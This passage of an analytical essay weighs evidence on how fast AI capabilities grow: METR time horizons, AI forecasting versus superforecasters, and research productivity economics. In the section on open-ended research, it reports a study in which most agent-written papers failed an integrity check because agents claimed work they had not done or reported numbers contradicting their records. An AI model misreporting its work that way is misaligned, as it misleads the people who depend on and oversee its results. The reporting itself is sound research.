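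By then METR was running out of hard tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and it now warns that measurements above 16 hours on that set of tasks are unreliable.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and harder tasks for METR's November update. They found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers.

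A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth in a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, had already estimated that pace and forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the fast growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, and predicted that the boost would fade once this training took up a sizeable share of computing power. METR's November figures do not yet show that slowdown, nor do they show a runaway acceleration. Cotra's median forecast in January was 24 hours by the end of the year. She soon thought this much too low, but it was close to METR's November figure.

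The growth rate is better established than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for errors in the recorded times people took to complete tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a measured horizon of 27 hours could really be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had used faster people on harder tasks, which could also distort the growth rate.

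Multiplying task length by the same factor also does not add the same difficulty each time. Nguyen and Fithian found that, for AI models, 30-minute tasks were hardly harder than 2-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but not the growth since 2025, which was on longer tasks.

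### Does a better model's advantage fade on longer tasks?

METR's curve can test whether better models lose their advantage as tasks lengthen. If they did, their success would fall faster than that of weaker models, giving them a larger β. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's original method, which gives each model its own β, with a version that uses one β for all models. The shared β better predicted held-out results on 11 of 12 measures. This may be partly because a simpler curve is less sensitive to noise, so β could still differ slightly between models.

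If β is the same for every model, the ratio between two models' odds of success is the same at every task length. The table applies GPT-5's β to two imaginary models, with horizons of one hour and eight hours.

| Length of task | Weaker model's success | Stronger model's success | Gap in percentage points | Stronger model's success as a multiple of the weaker's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 76% | 94% | 19 | 1.2 |
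| 1 hour | 50% | 84% | 34 | 1.7 |
| 8 hours | 16% | 50% | 34 | 3.2 |
| 64 hours | 3% | 16% | 12 | 4.8 |

As tasks get longer, the percentage-point gap between the two models' success rates widens and then narrows, because both models fail most of the longest tasks. But the ratio of the stronger model's success rate to the weaker model's keeps rising. The stronger model is worth more to someone who needs one of the longest tasks done, as people who hold the high-returns view predict. This result covers only software-related tasks with checkable answers.

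### What the 50% threshold hides

A model with a 50% success rate can be reliable on some tasks and consistently fail at others. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who could tell these groups apart would get reliable work from the model on some tasks well beyond its 80% horizon.

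Most users can't tell in advance, and for them the relevant horizon is much shorter. GPT-5's 80% horizon is less than a fifth of its 50% horizon, and extending the same curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about half a minute. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

METR expects the length of tasks that models can complete at high reliability to grow about as fast as the length they can complete at 50%, since the 50% and 80% trends are similar. If so, requiring high reliability delays the use of AI but does not rule it out. If task length doubles every 3.6 months and success rates fall with task length as they do for GPT-5, models would reach a given task length at 80% reliability about nine months after reaching it at 50%, and at 99% reliability about two and a half years after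 reaching it at 50%.

### Unfamiliar games

METR's agents get clear instructions, but players of ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games from the ARC Prize Foundation, get none and have to discover the rules and the goal by acting. At its launch in March 2026, people could solve all the games and leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% in a run that ARC Prize verified, using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported 79% for Claude Fable 5.2.

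An AI model can therefore succeed at a task without being told the goal. The 30-point difference between Astra's two scores also means that a low score can reflect the software around a model as much as the model's ability to reason. But a player learns of a win immediately, whereas a researcher may wait months to learn whether an idea was good. People can also already solve every game, so the test cannot measure ability beyond the human level.

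### Better models or longer thinking?

An AI model's time horizon can grow because developers build a better model or because the model reasons for longer before it answers. The difference matters in a contest because anyone with enough money can buy longer reasoning from a commercially available model, but they have to pay for it again on every task.

Larger training runs alone cannot explain the recent growth in task length. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute, which would only double task length under the simple step-error formula. The fits by Ho and colleagues imply that a doubling takes about three times as much, but training compute would still have to grow more than 40-fold every year to match the recent growth. Spending on computing power has grown far more slowly, so better methods and longer thinking must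 account for much of the rise.

One way to separate them is to stop a model from writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's 50% horizon under this restriction is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the test. The same researchers had expected, from data up to April 2026, that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes around the end of the decade. Models have therefore improved quickly even without written reasoning. The tasks differ from METR's, so comparing these minutes with METR's 27 hours does not measure how much written reasoning adds.

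Longer thinking brings diminishing returns. In 2025 Ord drew attention to OpenAI's chart for o1, an early reasoning model. Its accuracy in a mathematics competition rose from about 20% to about 80% as it did 100 times as much thinking. Each tenfold increase added about 30 percentage points, so the second required ten times as much extra thinking as the first for the same gain. The odds of a correct answer rose about 16-fold, which gives an elasticity of 0.6, close to the 0.55 that Neumann and Gros found for training in board games.

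The gains from extra thinking can be smaller still. In GENSTRAT's invented card games, it clearly helped only one of four model families. A rival can therefore make up for a slightly weaker model by paying for more thinking, but this soon becomes too expensive if the model is much weaker.

### Is the gap between checkable and open-ended work growing?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. They cite an experiment that all three helped run.

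Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe that experiment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for using the model, and separate credits for running experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

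The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They proposed approaches much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They left more than half of their $3,000 budget unspent, so more money would probably not have helped.

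Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. The sample is only two papers. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach.

A larger test in *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) had a similar outcome. Scientists at US national laboratories supplied unpublished ideas for follow-up research and listed the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had not done or reported numbers that contradicted its records. Requiring a paper to meet every condition hides partial progress, but an agent that invents results is of little use to anyone who cannot check them.

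METR's November update also included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

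A task can be hard for AI even when it has a clear measure of success. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The agents could measure their progress exactly, but the best achieved only 15% of the human-made technique's gain, apparently because they lacked good ideas.

This evidence shows that a gap exists, but whether it is growing depends on whether one measures it in hours of task length or months of delay. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the company's research tasks that take two to four hours, so their horizon on this work is roughly three hours. Suppose that this horizon and METR's 27-hour horizon both double every 3.6 months. After a year they would be about 30 and 270 hours. The gap would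 have grown from 24 hours to 240, but everyday research would still be about 11 months behind. METR has found similar exponential trends in several fields with very different horizons, which fits a constant delay better than a growing one.

The best evidence for a growing delay is Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Naam estimated METR-style horizons for recent models at 80% success and compared them with the companies' data on their own work. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. But Naam extrapolated the METR figures from a general capability index instead of measuring them directly. Staff may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would make progress look slower than it is.

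Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can score each attempt, so the delay should keep growing until developers find a way to train models on work that is slow or difficult to judge, or until skills learned on easily scored tasks carry over to that work. Epoch AI found progress speeding up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where scoring is easy, and cautioned that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

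### Competence and strategic return

A longer horizon is direct evidence that a model can do more work, and it only indirectly suggests that the model's owner will gain power. A firm that needs a 27-hour task done can already hire someone for three or four days. The model gives the firm an advantage only if it does the work more cheaply, faster or in far greater quantity than rivals can.

Rivals can often buy the same model. If they can only get one that is six months older, the current growth rate implies that its time horizon, the length of task it can complete, is about a third as long. That ratio stays the same as both horizons grow, but the advantage it gives depends on what the newer model's owner does with the longer horizon. In Vending-Bench 2, the record profit rose by a steady dollar amount each month while horizons grew exponentially.

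METR's tasks also have no opponent. A project to win an election or take over a market would last months or years, and other people would try to stop it. If the trend continued, models would reach tasks the length of a working year (about 2,000 hours) in a little under two years, but only for well-specified work that nobody resists. Judging a political strategy is more like the open-ended research at which agents fail. Breaking into a computer system is closer to the tasks METR measures, because the attacker knows at once whether it worked. Longer horizons are therefore stronger evidence of an AI's ability to gain power by hacking than by long-range planning.

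## Are human forecasts already close to the limit of what can be predicted?

Long-range planning depends on forecasting what other people will do, and the most testable claim of the low-returns view is about this skill. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many social outcomes have a high irreducible error, the part of prediction error that no reasoner could remove with the information available, and that trained people are already close to that limit. This limit comes from the events being forecast, whereas Chollet's bound concerns intelligence itself. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams with simple automated tools.

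### The Brier score

Researchers usually grade yes-or-no forecasts with the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)^2

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Before the US Senate election of November 2026, Good Judgment, a company that employs forecasters with exceptional records ("superforecasters"), gave the Democrat Josh Turek a 52% chance of winning Iowa. The betting site Polymarket gave him 43%. Turek won, so the superforecasters scored (0.52 − 1)^2, or 0.230, and Polymarket scored 0.325, where lower is better. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports averages of 0.086 and 0.101 over 16 races, assuming that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. Iowa accounts for about two-fifths of the gap between those averages,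 so 16 races are too few to show who is better.

Part of every score is due to chance. If the best possible estimate from the available information is q, and a forecaster says p, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)^2

The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the forecaster's own error. If q is 70%, a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average, and one who says 60% scores 0.22. The ten-point mistake adds only 0.01, so forecasters of quite different skill can have nearly the same score.

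### Telling noise from lack of skill

Nobody can observe q for an election, because it happens only once. But if the best forecasters had all reached the limit, they would give almost the same probabilities, and combining their forecasts would not improve accuracy.

Some forecasters fell short of the limit in the 2026 midterms. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) lists final estimates of the chance that Democrats would win the Senate, which ranged from about 50% at *The Economist* to 82% at Silver Bulletin. At least one of those two must have been about 16 points or more from the best possible estimate. The four highest estimates, including two from betting markets, were within seven points of one another. Forecasts near the limit would cluster like this, but so would forecasts that relied on the same polls.

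A *New York Times* analysis quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) fits the low-returns view better. For most of the race, prediction markets did no better than forecasts based on polls and similar indicators. They pulled ahead only near election day, when the polls were becoming outdated.

Crowds are also generally well calibrated, meaning that events they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions that found this, along with systematic bias in some important areas. But good calibration does not show that forecasters are near the limit of what can be predicted. If it rains on one day in ten, a forecaster who says 10% every day is perfectly calibrated without being able to tell which days will be wet.

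Daniel Reeves, who thinks humans may be near the limit, points to a 2010 study he co-wrote. It found that prediction markets were only 3% more accurate than simple statistical models for American football, and 6% for film revenues. The blogger Scott Alexander replies in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) that leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep games unpredictable. In the football data, markets beat always guessing 50% by only 0.04 Brier points, while professional forecasters on mostly geopolitical questions beat it by 0.13. Geopolitics is therefore more predictable than football, though this does not show how much forecasts could still improve.

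A cleaner test would use events that researchers can repeat. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) is using Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization. Researchers can replay a saved game many times and see the whole range of outcomes, which would let them estimate q directly and separate a forecaster's error from chance.

### AI against the best human forecasters

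The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of ten professional forecasters, called Pros, answers some of the same questions as AI bots. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots. In the table, zero means a tie and a negative number means the Pros did better. Figures up to spring 2026 come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, and the summer score from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on December 1.

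| Tournament | Top ten bots' score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 (implied by the p-value of 0.935) |

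The score depends on the logarithm of the probability that each team gave to what happened. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and −1.25 means about 1% less. The bots therefore closed almost all of a large gap in about a year.

The spring comparison used 99 shared questions. If the scores varied as much in a larger test, measuring the gap to within one point either way would take about 1,300 questions.

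Metaculus reports that nine of the ten individual Pros beat every bot in spring, but only four of ten did in summer. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots did better, scoring around −2. The single bot was therefore not at the limit of what can be predicted, although the teams' advantage could be partly luck.

Results on the Forecasting Research Institute's own benchmark, ForecastBench, are similar. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, which means that equally accurate forecasters would often differ by that much by chance. Seventeen submissions also ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary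 results on questions drawn from data series, such as share prices.

Questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites more often require judgment about one-off events. In April, superforecasters led the nearest AI on these questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. By July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters.

The superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so FRI compares them with newer systems by statistical extrapolation. FRI planned a new round for fall 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, even though randomised trials have shown that teams beat individuals. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound, since Narayanan and Kapoor's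 prediction is about teams.

Good Judgment also suspects AI systems of copying. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 ForecastBench entrants and found none that reliably beat the price they were shown. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. These two very different kinds of forecaster got similar scores, which could mean that both are near the limit of what can be predicted or that both imitated the price. The result can't distinguish these explanations, because a forecaster who simply repeats the price gets the same score as the price.

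### Has the prediction held?

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* contrasted two forecasts of when AI would match top human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver expected 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen expected one to two. Cowen was much closer. However, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, and AI only matching top forecasters would be consistent with their prediction.

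If "meaningfully outperform" means beating a team of top forecasters by more than chance would explain, the prediction has held so far. It is still unsettled, because AI matched those forecasters only this year and the tests are too small to detect a modest lead. If the low-returns view is right, scores will now flatten at or just above the human level. The prediction would fail if bots led the Pros by 10 or 20 points in several tournaments.

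A looser definition gives a different answer. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the best bot has already beaten most individual Pros in one tournament, and that bots held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus competition in August. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches. If speed counts, AI has already won, since he estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week.

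Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they do not know how much to allow for human weaknesses such as poor calibration. Top forecasters also now use AI for research, so a tie between bots and Pros may partly be a tie between AI and people assisted by AI. Those people have more than the "simple automated tools" mentioned in the original prediction.

The limit also depends on what information a forecaster can find. For example, one company's AI agent read official results in Amharic for a question about an Ethiopian election. Gathering more information lowers the error that better reasoning alone can't remove, and doing this better than other forecasters would still be an advantage over them.

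### How much better could forecasts get?

Alexander puts the chance that AI will forecast far better than the best humans at about 70%. He uses analogies to estimate the possible gain. For his lowest estimate, he assumes that AI will improve on the best humans by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models in Reeves's study. For his highest, he assumes that top forecasters are as far from the limit as top chess players are from the best possible play. He admits the calculations are rough, and in both cases he assumes a gain instead of measuring one.

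On these estimates, the best possible AI would give an average probability of 54% to 62% to events that a market prices at 50% and that go on to happen. Although these averages are fairly close to the market's 50%, the AI would typically have to disagree with the market by 14 to 24 points, in either direction, if both were well calibrated. Its Brier score would be between 0.23 and 0.19 on questions where the market scores 0.25.

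### Why chaos makes foresight expensive

If an error in measuring a chaotic system doubles every two days, the length of a useful forecast is

days = 2 × log2(largest tolerable error / starting error)

Measuring the present ten times more precisely extends the forecast by 6.6 days, a hundred times more precisely by 13.3 days, and about 33,000 times more precisely by 30 days. A cleverer forecaster with the same measurements has the same limit.

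Chaos shows that there is a limit to what can be predicted, but it does not show that human forecasters are close to it. Nobody can forecast six months ahead whether it will rain in London on a particular afternoon, though it is easy to forecast that July will be warmer than January. Some political questions are like the first forecast and others are like the second, and researchers do not know how quickly forecasting errors grow in politics.

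### Power without long-range foresight

Even if the prediction holds, a small advantage can be valuable to someone who can use it often. Suppose a market sells a contract for 60 cents that pays $1 if an event happens, and a buyer knows the true chance is 70%. The buyer's expected profit is 10 cents, or 17%, although the market's expected Brier score is only 0.01 worse than the buyer's. Over 100 independent bets like this, the buyer has about a 1% chance of losing money overall.

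Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, reports that the founder of one AI forecasting company described turning $35 into $2 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi. With fair bets and no skill, the chance of this is at most about 1 in 57,000, so luck is a poor explanation unless a great many people tried. The profit could still have come from reacting faster than other traders rather than forecasting further ahead. Such profits should shrink as rivals adopt similar systems and their trades correct the prices.

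An agent can also gain power by steering events, which requires less foresight than predicting them. In the chaotic system above, an uncorrected error grows about 33,000-fold in 30 days. An agent that measures and corrects the error every two days never lets it more than double. Similarly, a government can manage an economy it cannot forecast a year ahead, provided it can see what is happening and has the power to respond.

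To steer well, an agent needs conditional forecasts of what each of its possible actions would cause, such as how a tax cut would change the chance of a recession. When FRI tested AI systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted in November 2026 expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that steering people requires persuading them, and they expect AI to be no better than trained humans at getting people to act against their own interests.

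## Are new ideas getting harder to find?

Earlier scientists may already have made the easiest discoveries, leaving harder ones for their successors. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020) reports that the United States has multiplied its research effort by 23 since the 1930s, yet its technology improves no faster than it did then. For people who hold the low-returns view, this is the main evidence that thinking brings diminishing returns even when a whole civilisation does more of it.

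### The idea production function

Economists relate progress to research with a formula called the idea production function. In its simplest form,

growth rate of A = α × S

Here A is the level of technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and S is research effort, roughly the number of researchers. The parameter α is research productivity, the percentage growth that each researcher produces. If α never changed, a fixed number of researchers would produce the same percentage growth every year, and twice as many would produce twice the growth.

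A more general version lets past progress affect research productivity:

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S

If β is zero, each 1% gain in A takes the same research effort as the last. If β is positive, every 1% rise in A lowers research productivity by about β percent, and research effort has to grow β times as fast as A to keep A's growth rate steady. Some economists replace S with S^λ, where a λ below one accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work.

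Multiplying both sides by A gives the absolute gain instead of the percentage gain:

yearly gain in A = α × A^(1 − β) × S

Economists often write φ for the exponent 1 − β. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) compares a positive φ to standing on the shoulders of giants, because past discoveries help each researcher add more than earlier ones did, and a negative φ to fishing out a pond, because each researcher adds less. If β is between zero and one, φ is positive, so absolute gains get easier even though percentage growth gets harder.

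### Chips, crops, medicine and the economy

Bloom and colleagues usually measured effort by dividing research spending by the average wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. They then divided the rate of progress by this number.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures progress in computer chips by Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The paper treats this growth, about 35% a year, as constant from 1971 to 2014. Over the same period, research effort at 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers rose 18-fold. If effort in 1971 counts as one unit, research productivity fell from 35% per unit to 1.9% (35/18), a decline of 6.8% a year. Dividing 6.8 by 35 gives a β of about 0.2, meaning that productivity fell about 0.2% for each 1% increase in the number of transistors on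 a chip. Estimates of the total fall in productivity range from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on which firms' spending is counted.

| Field and period | Measure of progress | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 1971–2014 | Percentage growth in transistors per chip | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 |
| Corn seed, 1969–2009 | Percentage growth in yield | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7.2 |
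| Soybean seed, 1969–2009 | Percentage growth in yield | 23-fold | 19-fold | 6.3 |
| Wheat seed, 1969–2009 | Percentage growth in yield | 6-fold | 12-fold | 6.8 |
| Cotton seed, 1969–2009 | Percentage growth in yield | 11-fold | 4-fold | 2.5 |
| New drugs, 1970–2015 | Number approved | 9-fold | 5-fold | – |
| Cancer, 1975–2006 | Years of life saved | 14-fold (clinical trials) | 5-fold | – |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | Years of life saved | 24-fold (clinical trials) | 25-fold | – |
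| US economy, 1930s–2000s | Growth in output not explained by more labour or capital | 23-fold | 41-fold | 3.4 |

The size of the fall depends on what counts as research. When Bloom and colleagues included work on pesticides and herbicides, research productivity for cotton rose by about two-thirds instead of falling. When they counted all publications on cancer instead of only clinical trials, productivity fell by a factor of just 1.2. Cancer research also became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s before declining in productivity.

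But research productivity falls far more often than it rises. It declined in more than 85% of the publicly traded US firms that Bloom and colleagues examined, and according to the blog Nintil, a later study found the same pattern among firms in Germany and China. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD, Clancy found considerable agreement about what the data show. Researchers mostly disagree about how to interpret them.

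### Percentage gains or absolute gains?

Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. A commentator at Equitable Growth asks why percentage growth should be the benchmark.

Research productivity for chips fell steeply if progress is measured as percentage growth in transistors per chip, but rose enormously if it is measured as the number of transistors added. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors per chip by about three million. Research effort grew 18-fold over the same period, so each unit of research in 2014 added about 165,000 times as many transistors per chip as in 1971.

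This explanation does not work for the other fields. For seeds and the US economy, β is above one, so each researcher's absolute contribution shrank too. The economy's level of technology roughly tripled while research productivity fell 41-fold, so the absolute gain per researcher fell more than tenfold. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues already used absolute gains, because life expectancy rises by a fairly steady number of years per decade, and they still found a decline.

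Another objection, made by Alston and Pardey (2022) in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, is that Bloom and colleagues divide each year's growth by the same year's researchers, although research can take many years to affect growth and knowledge can lose its value. A fixed delay matters little if effort grows at a steady rate, because counting the earlier, smaller effort lowers every year's figure by the same proportion. Lost value matters more, because research that only makes up for it does not show up as progress. If pests overcome a crop's resistance, for example, plant breeders have to work just to keep yields where they were.

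### Did the average researcher get worse?

Research effort grew because employers hired more researchers, not because researchers became smarter. If the most capable people became researchers first, later recruits would have lowered the average ability, and research productivity would have fallen even if ideas were no harder to find.

Bloom and colleagues reply that their method allows for this, because less talented researchers earn less and so count for less. But they divide research spending by the average male graduate's wage. They acknowledge that if colleges now admit less able students, this wage has risen more slowly than the wage of a graduate of constant ability. They got similar results when they divided by GDP per person instead.

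Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the average ability of US researchers fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017, mainly because far more people went to college. The number of researchers grew by about 2.6% a year, but a 49% fall over 57 years is a loss of about 1.2% a year, so effort adjusted for ability grew by only about 1.4% a year. If technology improves by 1.5% a year, β is the ratio of the two growth rates:

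- without the adjustment, β = 2.6 / 1.5, or about 1.7
- with the adjustment, β = 1.4 / 1.5, or about 0.9

The adjusted figure implies that researchers of constant ability add about as much to technology in absolute terms as they ever did. Percentage growth still gets harder, but such models predict a long-run growth rate 1.85 times higher.

Ekerdt and Wu estimate the fall in researchers' ability from earnings, since nobody tested ability directly in 1960. They assume that earnings among graduates became more unequal entirely because the mix of people changed. If something else widened the gaps, the estimate could be wrong.

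Ekerdt and Wu (2026) have since added more direct evidence in a supplement. They report that scientists and engineers in a survey begun in 1997 had lower test scores than those in a survey begun in 1979, while other workers' scores showed no such shift. Inventors who first obtained a patent in the 2010s received about 42% fewer citations than those who first did so in the 1980s, after adjusting for year, field and number of co-inventors. Ekerdt and Wu caution that this gap could reflect less experience instead of less ability.

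Institutions and incentives also changed. Bloom and colleagues suggest that established firms may do more research only to protect their position, and that a relative decline in publicly funded science may have hurt everyone else's research. Duplicated work explains only part of the fall in research productivity. If doubling the number of researchers adds only 68% to effective effort (λ = 3/4), productivity in US research still falls by 4.1% a year instead of 5.3%.

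### Are ideas scarce, or just hard to use?

The most serious criticism is that Bloom and colleagues mostly infer the number of ideas from economic results. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives the example of plant breeders who keep producing better seeds that farmers don't buy. Yields would stagnate, and the breeders would seem to have run out of ideas.

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether research was producing fewer ideas and whether ideas were producing less growth. They used patents to count ideas and linked them to census records of US private employers from 1977 to 2021. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose over the period. So did a count of breakthrough patents, defined as those whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. The link between a firm's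 patents and its growth in sales per worker did not weaken, but other influences on growth weakened.

Within a firm, the elasticity of patents with respect to research spending rose from 0.26 to 0.48. A firm that doubled its research spending could expect about 20% more patents at the start of the period and about 39% more near the end. Returns to extra spending improved but were still diminishing, because both elasticities were below one.

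Fort and colleagues admit that patents cover only some ideas, and that unpatented ideas could be more important for growth and harder to find. They also acknowledge that firms may now benefit less from other firms' discoveries, a decline that would not show up in a firm's own patents.

Their argument is strongest for the whole economy, where competition, regulation and many other things affect growth. It is weakest for chips, because the number of transistors on a chip directly measures the technology and can't be lowered by poor marketing.

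If Fort and colleagues are right, their result partly supports both sides. It removes much of the evidence that ideas are running out and suggests that new ideas contribute as much to firms' growth as they ever did. But it also suggests that something other than a shortage of ideas has been holding growth back. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that a country full of geniuses is exactly what the economy needs if Bloom and colleagues are right. If the main obstacle is something else, such as markets that are slow to adopt new inventions, those geniuses would still add to growth, but more inventions alone would not remove the obstacle.

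A competitor may also gain more from research even as society gains less. In *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), Ando, Bessen and Wang used census data on US manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 and found that an extra dollar of research had come to add much more to a firm's output. But they also found that rivals' research had become more effective and made each firm's innovations obsolete sooner. This pattern suggests that firms must innovate faster to keep up and lose more if they fall behind. Strategic returns depend on a competitor's position relative to its rivals, so this result is stronger evidence for the high-returns view than slow growth across the economy is against it.

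### More minds and better minds

Bloom and colleagues measured what happens when a society adds more human minds. An AI developer might add better minds, which the formula does not represent separately. Ekerdt and Wu count a researcher with twice the ability as two researchers. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) makes the same assumption in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, where he multiplies the number of researchers on a task by their productivity. The assumption is convenient, but their data do not test it for minds beyond the human range.

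Even under this assumption, better minds could have very different effects in different fields. Suppose every researcher suddenly became ten times as productive and the number of researchers then stayed the same. Growth would start at ten times its usual rate and slow as ideas became harder to find. It would return to the usual rate once A^β had risen tenfold, which happens when A has risen by a factor of 10^(1/β).

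| | Chips (β = 0.2) | US economy (β = 3.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate at first | 350% a year | 15% a year |
| Time until growth returns to its usual rate | 13 years | 18 years |
| Rise in technology by then | 100,000-fold | 2-fold |
| Rise over the same time at the usual rate | 90-fold | 1.3-fold |

The figure for chips ignores physical limits, which would probably stop progress much earlier. The figure for the economy fits the low-returns view, because a tenfold improvement in every researcher brings only one temporary burst of extra growth. But if one country had such researchers, its rivals did not, and it could keep its discoveries to itself, its technology would end up about 50% more productive than theirs. The burst would last longer if the AI systems kept multiplying or improving, which depends on whether AI research can sustain itself. It would end sooner if slow experiments held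 the researchers back.

A better mind might also have a lower β, because part of the decline in research productivity may come from the limits of human learning. Bloom and colleagues cite Benjamin Jones's earlier finding that inventors now get their first patent at a later age and work in larger teams, apparently because they have more to learn before they can add anything new. In his 2025 paper, Jones suggests that AI could overcome this limit, because one system can draw on far more knowledge than any person. If β for the economy fell from 3.4 to 1.7, the tenfold improvement would raise technology about fourfold instead of twofold.

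If ideas are getting scarcer for reasons unrelated to human minds, β would be the same for researchers of any intelligence. We cannot tell from the historical record whether the cause is this or the limits of human minds, because the record contains no period in which researchers became far more intelligent while their number stayed the same.

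## Do exceptional people achieve disproportionately more?

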